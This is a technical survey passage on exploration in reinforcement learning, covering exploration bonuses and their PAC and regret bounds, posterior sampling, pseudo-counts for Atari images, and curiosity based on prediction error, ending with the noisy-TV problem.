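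They also proved that this speed means giving up the PAC-MDP guarantee. No algorithm is PAC-MDP if its bonus is never larger than β/nᵖ, for some constant β and some p > 1/2. The 1/√n bonus has p = 1/2, exactly at the limit, so this result does not rule it out.

The counterexample is a bandit with two arms. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The safe arm always pays slightly less than 3/4, and the agent knows this. With p = 1 and β = 2.5, the bonus falls to 0.019 after 134 pulls of the risky arm, but the average payoff still has a standard deviation of 0.037. With probability above 0.15, the average is then so low that the risky arm looks worse than the safe one even with the bonus, and the agent switches to the safe arm. Without new data, the risky arm's estimate and bonus stay the same, so the agent never switches back. It loses about 0.019 on every later step,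 but a PAC-MDP algorithm can make only a polynomial number of such mistakes.

A 1/√n bonus avoids this because it shrinks at the same rate as the standard deviation of the average.

Kolter and Ng did not reject faster-decaying bonuses. They call the bandit "a fairly extreme setting", and the loss in it is small. Their algorithm aims to match the Bayesian policy, which maximises expected reward over a finite horizon given the agent's prior beliefs. That policy isn't PAC-MDP either, because it skips exploration that would not raise expected reward within the horizon. Their algorithm makes at most on the order of SAH⁶/ε² mistakes relative to the Bayesian policy, ignoring logarithms, compared with S²AH⁶/ε³ for MBIE-EB relative to the true optimum.

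The negative result holds for a fixed β, so it doesn't contradict the polynomial bound that Szita and Lőrincz prove for OIM against the true optimum. Their theorem requires a larger imaginary reward as ε shrinks, and in the bandit a larger β makes the permanent loss smaller.

### Adding up the bonuses

The 1/√n form also leads to a short regret proof. The standard example is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It is close to MBIE-EB but works in episodes of H steps. Before episode k, the agent runs value iteration on its estimated model, with a bonus added to every action, to compute a value Vₖ and a policy πₖ. It then follows πₖ during the episode.

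1. The values are optimistic, so Vₖ(s₁) is at least V∗(s₁). The regret in episode k is therefore at most Vₖ(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁), the gap between the return the agent computes for its policy and the return the policy really has.
2. That gap is a sum over the steps of the episode. Each step contributes its bonus, the error of the estimated model there, and noise that averages out to zero. The model error is about as large as the bonus, since the bonus was chosen to cover it.
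3. Total regret is therefore at most a constant times the sum of all the bonuses. A pair that the agent visits N times contributes β(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N), which is at most 2β√N.
4. Over T steps, the visits to all S·A pairs add up to T. The sum of their square roots is largest when every pair gets T/(SA) visits, and it then equals √(SAT). The bonuses add up to at most 2β√(SAT).

With 10 states, 2 actions and a million steps, 2√(SAT) is about 8,900, or less than 0.009 per step. Four times as many steps would halve the per-step average. The proof needs no separate argument for unexplored states because optimism already accounts for them, as in R-max.

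The size of β is one of two complications that determine the other factors. If returns can be as large as H, Hoeffding's inequality makes β proportional to H. Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller bonus when the next states have similar values, because it uses the variance of those values instead of the worst case. Jin and colleagues explain that the variances over a whole episode add up to order H², rather than the H³ obtained by adding the maximum variance of H² for each of H steps. This removes a factor of √H from the regret.

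The other complication, in step 2, is that the agent computes Vₖ from the same data as its model, so their errors are related and the usual inequalities do not apply. Azar, Osband and Munos use V∗ instead of Vₖ and bound the difference between the two separately. This adds a term of order S²AH³, which does not grow with the number of episodes but can be much larger than the other terms in early episodes.

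No algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes, K. Suppose each state is a separate bandit. In K episodes, each of the S·A arms gets about K/(SA) trials, too few to detect a difference in average payoff smaller than about √(SA/K). An agent that picks the wrong arm can therefore lose about that much per episode, or √(SAK) in total.

### From R-max to a matching bound

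The PAC bounds improved first. Strehl and colleagues listed the best ones in 2009, leaving out logarithms:

- R-max: S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶)
- Delayed Q-learning: SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)
- Lower bound for any algorithm: SA/ε²

Delayed Q-learning is a model-free algorithm that updates a table entry only after collecting a batch of samples for it. Its sample bound grows linearly with S because it estimates only S·A values, whereas a model has S²·A transition probabilities. Building a model therefore seemed to require more samples by a factor of S.

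*Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) introduced Mormax, a version of R-max that keeps collecting fresh batches of data and changes its model only when a value has dropped noticeably. The model therefore has to be accurate only for the few value functions that the agent plans with, not for every possible one. This lowers the sample complexity bound to SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶), which matches the lower bound's dependence on S, A and ε.

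These worst-case bounds are a poor guide to which algorithm learns faster. Strehl and Littman report that MBIE and MBIE-EB "greatly outperform" Delayed Q-learning in practice, although Delayed Q-learning's bound scales better with S.

Regret bounds developed in a similar way. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, learns in one continuous run without discounting. Like MBIE, it plans in the most favourable MDP inside a confidence region, and it replans whenever the visit count of some pair has doubled. Its regret is at most of order D·S·√(AT), where the diameter D is the average time the agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. The confidence region is wide enough to include unlikely transitions. *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2010) gives the example of RiverSwim, where an agent has to learn that no action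 leads directly from the first four states to the sixth. A region of UCRL2's kind still allows a small probability of such a jump even after many trials in which it never happened. UCBVI removes a factor of √S by putting the bonus on the values instead.

Jin and colleagues then gave Q-learning the same kind of guarantee. Their version starts every entry at H and always takes the action with the highest entry. On the t-th update of an entry, it adds a bonus proportional to √(H³/t) and uses the learning rate (H+1)/(H+t). The usual rate of 1/t would weight all updates equally, including early ones based on values that were still far too high, and the regret could grow exponentially with H. With the new rate, roughly the latest t/H updates determine the entry, so the bonus must be larger than H/√t to cover the error in an average of only t/H samples. With a Bernstein bonus, the regret is within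 a factor of √H of the lower bound. The agent stores S·A·H values, compared with S²·A·H for a model. In *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (2019), Dong, Wang and colleagues adapted the method to discounted rewards and obtained a PAC bound of SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁷).

The remaining problem was the burn-in, the number of episodes before an algorithm's bound reaches the optimal rate. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the burn-ins of earlier algorithms and then eliminated the burn-in. Their setting allows transition probabilities to differ from step to step within an episode, which makes the lower bound √(SAH³K) for K episodes, or HK if that is smaller. The last column of the table applies the formulas to an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and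 logarithms.

| Algorithm | Burn-in in episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | S³AH³ | 2 million |
| UCB-Advantage (2020), model-free | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 1.6 × 10³⁴ |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁵ | 2 million |
| MVP (2021) | S³AH | 20,000 |
| Modified MVP (2023) | none | 1 |

MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) is related to UCBVI with a Bernstein bonus. The modified version re-estimates an action's effects only when its visit count reaches a power of two, and it uses only the newer half of the data. Each estimate therefore changes at most log₂K times. This leaves few enough combinations of model and value function for the proof to cover them all, which handles the dependence between the two that caused UCBVI's extra term.

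The result also gives a PAC bound of SAH³/ε² episodes, which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors. For the ten-state environment in which R-max's published threshold allowed more than a trillion trials, this formula gives 20,000 episodes (with ε = 1 for the total reward, or 0.1 per step). But the formula omits a logarithm raised to the fifth power, and including it, with δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant set to 1, raises the guarantee to about a trillion episodes. The theorem shows how the number of samples has to grow with S, A, H and ε, but it is no more useful as a practical estimate than R-max's threshold.

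A second theorem in the same work gives a tighter bound when rewards are sparse. The expected regret is at most of order √(SAH²K·v∗), up to logarithmic factors, where v∗ is the value of the best policy. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, v∗ is at most 1 rather than H, so the bound is smaller by a factor of √H.

### What is still open

An ordinary MDP has the same transition probabilities at every step, so the agent has less to learn. For this case, with a total reward of at most 1 per episode, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound of √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms that do not involve H, in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. The leading term is the same as for contextual bandits, where the agent's actions do not affect which states it sees later. With enough episodes, then, having to plan ahead increases worst-case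 regret by at most logarithmic factors, however long the horizon is.

With 10 states and 2 actions, the extra term S⁸A³ is 800 million, and the leading term √(SAK) does not match it until K reaches about 3 × 10¹⁶. An earlier bound has a much smaller extra term, S²A·log H, but its leading term also contains log H. For any ordinary horizon, the earlier bound is still better. The main open question is whether an algorithm can eliminate both the horizon dependence and the burn-in. In the discounted case, the optimal regret rate is √(SAT/(1−γ)³), and according to *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023), the earlier algorithms that reached it also had long burn-ins.

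### Posterior sampling

Optimistic algorithms depend on a confidence interval that somebody has to design, and a loose interval makes the agent explore too much. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) does without one. Strens proposed the method in 2000, and Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved a regret bound for it in 2013. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. In each episode, it

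1. draws one MDP at random from its current distribution,
2. computes the best policy for that MDP,
3. follows this policy until the episode ends, and
4. updates the distribution with what it has observed, using Bayes' rule.

With a table of states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution over next-state probabilities. To update it, the agent only needs to count how often each action in each state led to each next state. While the counts are low, the sampled MDPs vary widely, and in some of them an untried action leads to a large reward, so the agent tries it. As the counts grow, the samples settle near the true MDP and the agent explores less.

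Suppose the agent on the 20-state lock knows there is a reward at the end and considers every combination equally likely. It draws a combination that fits everything it has seen and enters it until a wrong action ends the episode. Each state causes a failed episode with probability one half, so the agent opens the lock after 11 episodes on average, as the agent with the notebook does. It explores at random, but it draws one plan and follows it for the whole episode, whereas a dithering agent draws each action separately.

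Given the data so far, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average, and the regret proof does not need optimistic values. Expected regret then depends only on the difference between the value of πₖ in the sampled MDP and its value in the true one, which shrinks as data accumulate. Osband, Russo and Van Roy prove an expected regret bound of order H·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations, PSRL had far lower regret than UCRL2 on RiverSwim.

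This bound holds only on average over the prior, so it is a weaker kind of guarantee than UCBVI's, which holds in every MDP. If the true environment is very unlikely under the prior, the bound guarantees little about the agent's performance there. PSRL also needs a distribution over complete MDPs, which is easy to maintain with a table of counts, but deep versions can only approximate it.

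## How do pseudo-counts extend visit counts to images?

The tabular algorithms need the agent to return to the same states many times, but an agent that plays a video game from the screen almost never does. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels, and moving one enemy by a single pixel produces a new frame. Almost every frame has a visit count of zero when the agent reaches it, so a bonus of β/√n(s) is the same nearly everywhere and does not guide exploration.

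A person watching would say that the agent has been in this room a thousand times, regardless of where the enemy was. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan et al., 2016) introduced the pseudo-count, which is something like that person's count. It is computed from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible frame and adjusts these probabilities after each frame the agent sees.

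### Turning probabilities into a count

Suppose the model gives frame s the probability ρ, and would give it the probability ρ′ after one more sighting. If the model were simply a table with N sightings of s in M frames, these would be

ρ = N/M and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(M + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues impose the same two equations on any density model and treat N and M as unknowns. The first equation gives M = N/ρ. Substituting this into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and therefore

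N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the pseudo-count. It is small if seeing s once more multiplies the probability of s by a large factor, and large if the probability hardly changes.

If a table records 4 visits to a state in 100 frames, the state's probability is ρ = 0.04 before another visit and ρ′ = 5/101 after it, and the formula returns exactly 4. A model that generalises might give a frame it has never seen a probability of 0.01, because the frame resembles others, and 0.0125 after seeing it once. The pseudo-count is then 0.01 × 0.9875/0.0025 = 3.95, so the agent gets roughly the same bonus for this new frame as for a state it has visited four times.

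The pseudo-count also includes any imaginary sightings built into the model. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies the formula to a table of four labels that starts with one imaginary sighting of each, and gets the true count plus one. The formula also needs a model that is "learning-positive", meaning that seeing a frame never makes the model assign it a lower probability. Otherwise, the pseudo-count can be negative.

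The 2016 experiments used a model called CTS (Context Tree Switching), which shrinks each frame to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. That still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible images. CTS predicts each pixel from up to four of its neighbours, with separate statistics for each position on the screen, and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A new frame therefore gets a fairly high probability if its parts are familiar, for example if the agent has seen the enemy and the ladder in those positions before, but never in the same frame.

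The density model determines which states count as similar. Under CTS, states are similar when they have the same local patterns in the same places, which may have little to do with what matters in the game. Bellemare and colleagues left this issue open, noting only that the choice of model "induces a particular metric over the state space".

### Why the bonus uses a square root

Researchers who worked on artificial curiosity had already proposed rewarding an agent for what it learns. One such reward is the information gain. Take a density model that is a weighted mixture of many simpler ones. The information gain of a frame is the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the weights before and after the model sees it. This is often impractical to compute, but the prediction gain is easy:

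PG = log ρ′ − log ρ

Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of learning-positive models,

information gain ≤ PG ≤ 1/N

The second inequality follows from the formula for N, which rearranges to 1/N = (ρ′/ρ − 1)/(1 − ρ′). Since ρ′/ρ = e^PG and 1 − ρ′ ≤ 1, we get 1/N ≥ e^PG − 1 ≥ PG. For the unseen frame above, PG is log 1.25, or 0.22, and 1/N is 0.25.

In a table, N is the true count, so a bonus proportional to either gain is never larger than β/n. As Kolter and Ng proved, no algorithm with such a bonus is PAC-MDP. Bellemare and colleagues therefore used the slower-shrinking form from MBIE-EB:

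bonus = β/√(N + 0.01), with β = 0.05

This gives a bonus of 0.5 for a new frame, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100. In the researchers' own comparison on 60 Atari games, this bonus did better after 200 million frames than prediction gain or a bonus of 1/N. The theory behind this choice covers only the tabular case. The researchers said they were "confident" that someone could prove similar guarantees for images, but they did not prove any.

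### When pseudo-counts match real counts

A pseudo-count may not grow in proportion to the real count, but Bellemare and colleagues give two conditions under which the ratio of the two converges to a fixed value. The model's probability for a frame must approach a fixed multiple, r, of the frame's true frequency. The change in that probability after one more sighting must also approach a fixed multiple, ṙ, of the change that sighting makes to the frame's observed frequency. For a rare frame, the ratio is then close to r/ṙ. Both multiples are 1 when the model is a table of observed frequencies, even one with a few imaginary sightings added.

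The condition on ṙ restricts the learning rate. After t frames, one more sighting changes a table's frequencies by an amount of order 1/t, so the model's learning rate must shrink at that pace. Consider a simple model that moves every probability a fraction α of the way towards the latest frame. Its pseudo-count works out as ρ(1 − α)/α. Suppose a frame makes up 1% of the first million, so its true count is 10,000:

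| Learning rate α | Pseudo-count after a million frames |
|---|---|
| 1/t | about 10,000 |
| 1/t^(2/3) | about 100 |
| constant 0.001 | about 10 |

The model's probability for the frame can be accurate in all three cases, but with the constant rate, the pseudo-count stays near 10 however long the agent plays, so the bonus stops shrinking.

Bellemare and colleagues tested CTS on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. A scripted player waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked up for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because frames with the chicken at the top and bottom of the road are similar.

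By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers. The ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong. Changing β can correct for pseudo-counts that are too small by the same factor in every state, but it can't correct the ratio.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Pseudo-counts became famous for a result on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with three levels of 24 rooms each. To leave the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. The score stays at zero until the player reaches the key, and one wrong step on the way can kill the player. Most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero on average.

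Bellemare and colleagues added their bonus to Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a deep neural network. They ran it five times on each of five hard games. To make the games less predictable, the emulator ignored the agent's choice on a quarter of frames and repeated the previous action. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, or nearly ten days of continuous play, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, when one run was consistently scoring 6,600.

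Besides adding the bonus, the agent moved each value towards a mixture of the usual Q-learning target and the Monte Carlo return, which is the discounted reward it collected over the rest of the episode. With the usual target alone, a bonus moves back only one state at a time and may fade before it gets far. The Monte Carlo return carries it back over the whole episode at once. An agent with the bonus but without the Monte Carlo return still explored more than an agent with no bonus, but its value estimates and play soon deteriorated.

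In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) later tested the bonus and the Monte Carlo return separately. On the hardest games, neither helped much alone, but an agent using both learned quickly. The scores therefore reflect both the exploration bonus and a learner fast enough to use it. When Bellemare and colleagues added the same kind of bonus to A3C, a method that learns a policy and a value function side by side, the agent's average score was only 142.5 after 200 million frames. It rose to 1,127 when they stopped treating each lost life as the end of an episode.

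### A better density model

CTS is a crude model of images, so Ostrovski and colleagues replaced it with a small version of PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from those before it. PixelCNN uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about an object in one part of the screen carries over to the rest, which changes which frames count as similar.

It also violates the assumptions behind pseudo-counts. The theory requires a learning rate that falls as 1/t, but the network trained most reliably at a constant rate. A training step can also overshoot and make the frame it was meant to learn less probable. Ostrovski and colleagues dealt with this by setting negative prediction gains to zero and multiplying the rest by 0.1/√t:

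N = 1/(exp(0.1 · PG/√t) − 1)

Here t is the total number of training steps, regardless of which frames the agent saw. For small prediction gains, the bonus 1/√N is then roughly proportional to √PG/t^(1/4). The same prediction gain therefore produces a tenth of the bonus at step ten million that it does at step one thousand, even in a room the agent has never entered before. A true count would give a new room the full bonus at any time.

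PixelCNN beat CTS on 52 of 57 Atari games by highest score. On Private Eye, another game with sparse rewards, it reached 15,807 against 8,359, and on Venture 1,356 against 82. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, the cruder model was ahead, with 3,706 against 2,514. (These are averages over only three runs.)

Ostrovski and colleagues thought one side effect of the constant learning rate was useful. Because the network keeps adapting to recent frames, a change of room always remains slightly surprising. The agent kept returning to one side of a room with a torch in it, although there was no reward there, and they suggest that such places act as milestones. This behaviour helped, but it arises because the bonus doesn't fade with repeated visits, which a count-based bonus should do.

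### Hashing

A simpler approach is to sort frames into groups and count visits to each group. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, did this with a hash function, which turns a state into a short code:

φ(s) = sgn(A·g(s)), with bonus β/√n(φ(s))

The function g turns the state into a vector, and A is a fixed random matrix with k rows. Each row defines a random plane through the origin, and each bit of the code records which side of that plane the vector is on. States whose vectors are separated by a small angle therefore tend to get the same code. The method fits the pseudo-count framework because a table of code frequencies is a density model.

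The designer controls similarity here through k and g. If two states are one degree apart, they share a code with probability 84% for k = 32, the setting for simulated control tasks, but only 24% for k = 256, the setting for Atari pixels. For g, Tang and colleagues tried three options on Atari:

- Raw pixels scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.
- Hand-designed features, which record the average colour in each cell of a coarse grid, scored 238.
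- Codes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct frames, scored 75. These codes have to stay fairly stable while the autoencoder trains, or the agent's old counts end up attached to the wrong frames.

The pseudo-count agent scored far higher, at 3,439, but it used a different learner. Tang and colleagues used a policy-gradient method that discards its experience after each update, and they note that A3C had also scored poorly with pseudo-counts. On Frostbite, even the raw-pixel hash raised their learner's score from 2,869 to 4,683.

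They also noted that their method, unlike tabular algorithms such as R-max, does not make the agent optimistic about actions it has never tried. The agent receives its bonus only after reaching a new state, so it has to get there the first time by some other means, usually random actions. The same is true of the CTS bonus. Like Bellemare and colleagues, they counted states rather than state-action pairs. Counting pairs brought no significant improvement, perhaps because the policy was random enough to try most actions anyway.

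### Counting by what comes next

Pixel similarity can overstate or understate how similar two states are. When the player in Montezuma's Revenge picks up the key, the screen barely changes, but the player can now open doors. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018) starts from a measure of similarity based on what happens next. The successor representation Ψ(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. Two states are similar if the agent's policy leads from them to the same states.

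The sum of the entries for a state s, ‖Ψ(s)‖, is indirectly linked to the state's visit count. The sum must eventually reach 1/(1−γ) for every state, because the agent is always somewhere, but it starts at zero and each visit to s brings it closer to that value. A small sum therefore indicates a state with few visits, so Machado and colleagues use 1/‖Ψ(s)‖ as the bonus.

They support this with a theorem about a modified representation, Ψ̃, which adds one imaginary transition out of each state:

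γ/(n(s)+1) − γ²/(1−γ) ≤ (1 + γ) − ‖Ψ̃(s)‖ ≤ γ/(n(s)+1)

At γ = 0.95, the two bounds are about 18 apart, while the term containing the count is at most 0.95. The theorem shows that the count affects the sum, but at ordinary discount factors the count can't be inferred from it. The rest of the sum depends on how often the agent has visited the states that follow.

The experiments are more convincing. A model-based agent that used Ψ̃ scored 3.1 million on RiverSwim, about the same as E3 and R-max, and 7.3 million on SixArms, more than either but less than MBIE. The deep version averaged 1,395 on Montezuma's Revenge after 100 million frames, compared with 2,942 for CTS and 1,672 for PixelCNN. It has no density model, but its features come from a network that also learns to predict the next frame. Without that task, the score fell to 100, so pixels still partly determine which states are treated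 as similar.

*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the successor representation with a representation that also accounts for rewards. On RiverSwim, this raised the return of a simple model-free agent from 1.2 million to 3.0 million. The average return also rose on SixArms, but its confidence interval was wider than the average.

### Counting with coin flips

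*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) removed the density model and its restrictions. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips a coin that gives +1 or −1 and stores the result with the state. It then trains a network to predict the flip from the state.

Because the coin flips are random, the network's best prediction for a state is the average of all the flips stored with it. After n visits, the square of this average has an expected value of 1/n. For example, after three visits, the flips all agree with probability 1/4, and the squared average is 1. Otherwise, two flips cancel, so the average is ±1/3 and its square is 1/9. The expected value is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3.

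A single coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the agent flips d coins per visit and averages the d squares, which divides the variance by d. The bonus is the square root of this average, approximately 1/√n. The network can have any architecture and can train on random batches of old data, which the theory of density-based pseudo-counts does not allow.

The method reproduces tabular counts exactly when every state has its own separate input. With images, the network's architecture and training determine which states share a count. The network tends to output a value near zero for a frame unlike any in its training data, which wrongly gives that frame a very large count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second, untrained network, scaled so that an unfamiliar frame starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. They also train more often on states that seem rare.

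They then checked the estimates against true counts, using 84 × 84 images of a 42 × 42 grid. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses were close to the true values. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to cells the agent had visited once and cells it had visited 25 times. Accurate counts did not raise the score on Montezuma's Revenge, where all the exploration methods they tested performed about equally well.

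Researchers have since applied coin-flip counts to language models. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), *Count Counts* (2025) and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) use them to estimate how unfamiliar a piece of text or a reasoning step is.

### Recent variants

Some newer methods return to explicit measures of similarity. *SUN* (2026) counts how many stored states lie close to a given one, so the choice of distance determines which states are similar. It updates the neighbours' counts whenever it stores a new state. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts over a learned set of codes instead of a fixed grid, because a grid can separate neighbouring points. It uses the counts to keep an agent that learns from a fixed data set away from unfamiliar actions, rather than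 to encourage exploration. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes an information-gain bonus directly from random features, without training a network for it.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest successor to the coin-flip method. A network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network plus noise of variance σ², drawn anew on each visit. As with coin flips, the best prediction is the average of the targets seen so far, and after n visits its expected squared distance from the noise-free output is σ²/n. Without noise, the method becomes random network distillation (RND), whose bonus is the error in predicting a fixed random network's output.

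Fang and colleagues report a score of 8,238 on Montezuma's Revenge, against 5,494 for RND and 1,400 for hashing. The lead is hard to judge because they list a standard error of 0.0 for every competing method on this game. Their bonus is the squared distance, without the square root that Lobel and colleagues take. Once the network has converged, this bonus shrinks as 1/n, which is too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee. The derivation assumes that the noisy targets for different states are independent. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail for similar states because a neural network produces the targets.

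## What does curiosity based on prediction error reward?

A count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere. A prediction-error bonus depends on how badly the agent predicts what happens next. The agent trains a model on its own experience, and the model's error at each step is the bonus for that step. This is Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity from 1991, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write as

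bonus = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

where f(s, a) is the predicted next state and s′ is the actual one. The error is usually high in places the agent has rarely visited, and it falls as the model trains on them, so the bonus can stand in for a count. But the error also depends on how hard the next state is to predict, however often the agent has seen it.

### Why pixels are a poor thing to predict

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The model cannot predict where every leaf will be in the next frame, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. An error summed over pixels also gives most weight to whatever fills the screen, so a textured wall can produce a larger error than a key.

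Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it (such as a vehicle driven by someone else), and things it neither controls nor is affected by. They wanted a bonus that ignores only the last group. Designing suitable features by hand for each environment would be slow, so they trained a network to find them.

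### How the Intrinsic Curiosity Module works

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each state s into a vector of features, φ(s). In the experiments, a state was four consecutive frames, each shrunk to 42 × 42 grey pixels, and φ(s) had 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model takes φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its loss, L_I, is low when it gives the true action a high probability.
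3. A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). Its loss is L_F = ½‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

The bonus is the forward model's error, scaled by a constant η:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The models train on the joint loss (1 − β)L_I + βL_F, with β = 0.2, while the policy trains to maximise the bonus plus any reward from the environment.

If the encoder were trained on the forward loss alone, it could minimize that loss by giving every state the same features. The forward model would then never be wrong, and the bonus would always be zero. The inverse loss rules this out, because identical features contain no information about the action. Training with the inverse loss also does not push the encoder to represent details of the image that do not help identify the agent's action, such as the movement of leaves.

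The same reasoning applies to the vehicle with another driver, even though the agent needs to know about it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that inverse features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

### Doom and Super Mario

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of the 3D game Doom. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest in a map of nine rooms, and no other reward from the game. An episode ended after 2,100 steps. They trained each version of the agent three times with A3C, including one version with no bonus and one whose bonus was the error in predicted pixels.

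When the agent started at one of 17 places chosen at random, some of them near the vest, all versions could learn the task, and ICM learned much faster than plain A3C. When it started in a room 270 steps away, plain A3C failed, while both kinds of curiosity succeeded. From 350 steps away, only ICM succeeded, with a perfect score in two of its three runs. An agent given random numbers in place of the bonus failed even from 270 steps away, so a varying reward is not enough by itself.

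To test resistance to noise, Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the image with white noise. ICM still got a perfect score when starting 270 steps from the goal, but pixel-based curiosity did much worse than it had without the noise.

In Super Mario Bros., the agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level, and to dodge and kill enemies, without any reward from the game. Pathak and colleagues suggest that this was because an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the game. The agent never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Like the count bonuses for images, ICM rewards only what the agent has reached, so the agent had no indication that there was anything beyond the pit.

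Training on the first level also helped on the second. With the same amount of further training, the experienced agent travelled an average distance of 466, against 400 for one that started from scratch. Pathak and colleagues also report that it beat an agent with more total training, but that agent averaged 456, and the difference is smaller than the standard errors, which were above 30. On the third level, further training made the agent worse, and its distance fell from 319 to 98. It had reached a point it could not pass, and the familiar part before that point no longer produced a bonus, so its policy deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

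### Fifty-four environments without rewards

Burda and colleagues then trained agents only on a curiosity reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. They also removed the signal that an episode has ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game, where it can already predict most of what happens.

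The researchers compared four kinds of features for the forward model. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Features from a variational autoencoder did no better than the remaining two kinds and were less stable. With inverse features, as in ICM, the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games (the appendix gives 71%, for most of training). With features from a random network that was never trained, it did so in 70%. Random features have the advantage of keeping the forward model's target fixed during training.

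Learned features transferred better than random ones. After training on one Mario level, inverse features helped on two new levels, while random features helped only on the one with the same colour scheme as the training level. The strongest Mario agent, which used random features and 2,048 parallel copies of the game, discovered 11 levels.

These scores measure exploration only indirectly. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers often arrange new sights along the path to a higher score. In Breakout, hitting more bricks makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. In Pong, the curious agent maximised the number of bounces instead of its score, and in a few games curiosity did worse than random play. A maze with a single reward in the farthest of nine rooms gave clearer evidence. An agent without a bonus never found the reward, but agents with the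 bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, and its model predicts the average of the n tosses so far. The expected squared error on the next toss is

1/4 + 1/(4n)

The first term is the variance of the coin flip. The second is the error in the agent's estimate of the average, and only this term shrinks with practice.

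| Tosses so far | Prediction-error bonus | Count bonus, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.250025 | 0.01 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a coin that gives a permanent bonus of 0.25 per toss is worth 25, counting one toss per step. A new room whose bonus starts at 1 and halves on each visit is worth less than 2, so an agent that maximises the prediction-error bonus keeps tossing the coin. This is the noisy-TV problem, named after the example of a TV showing static.

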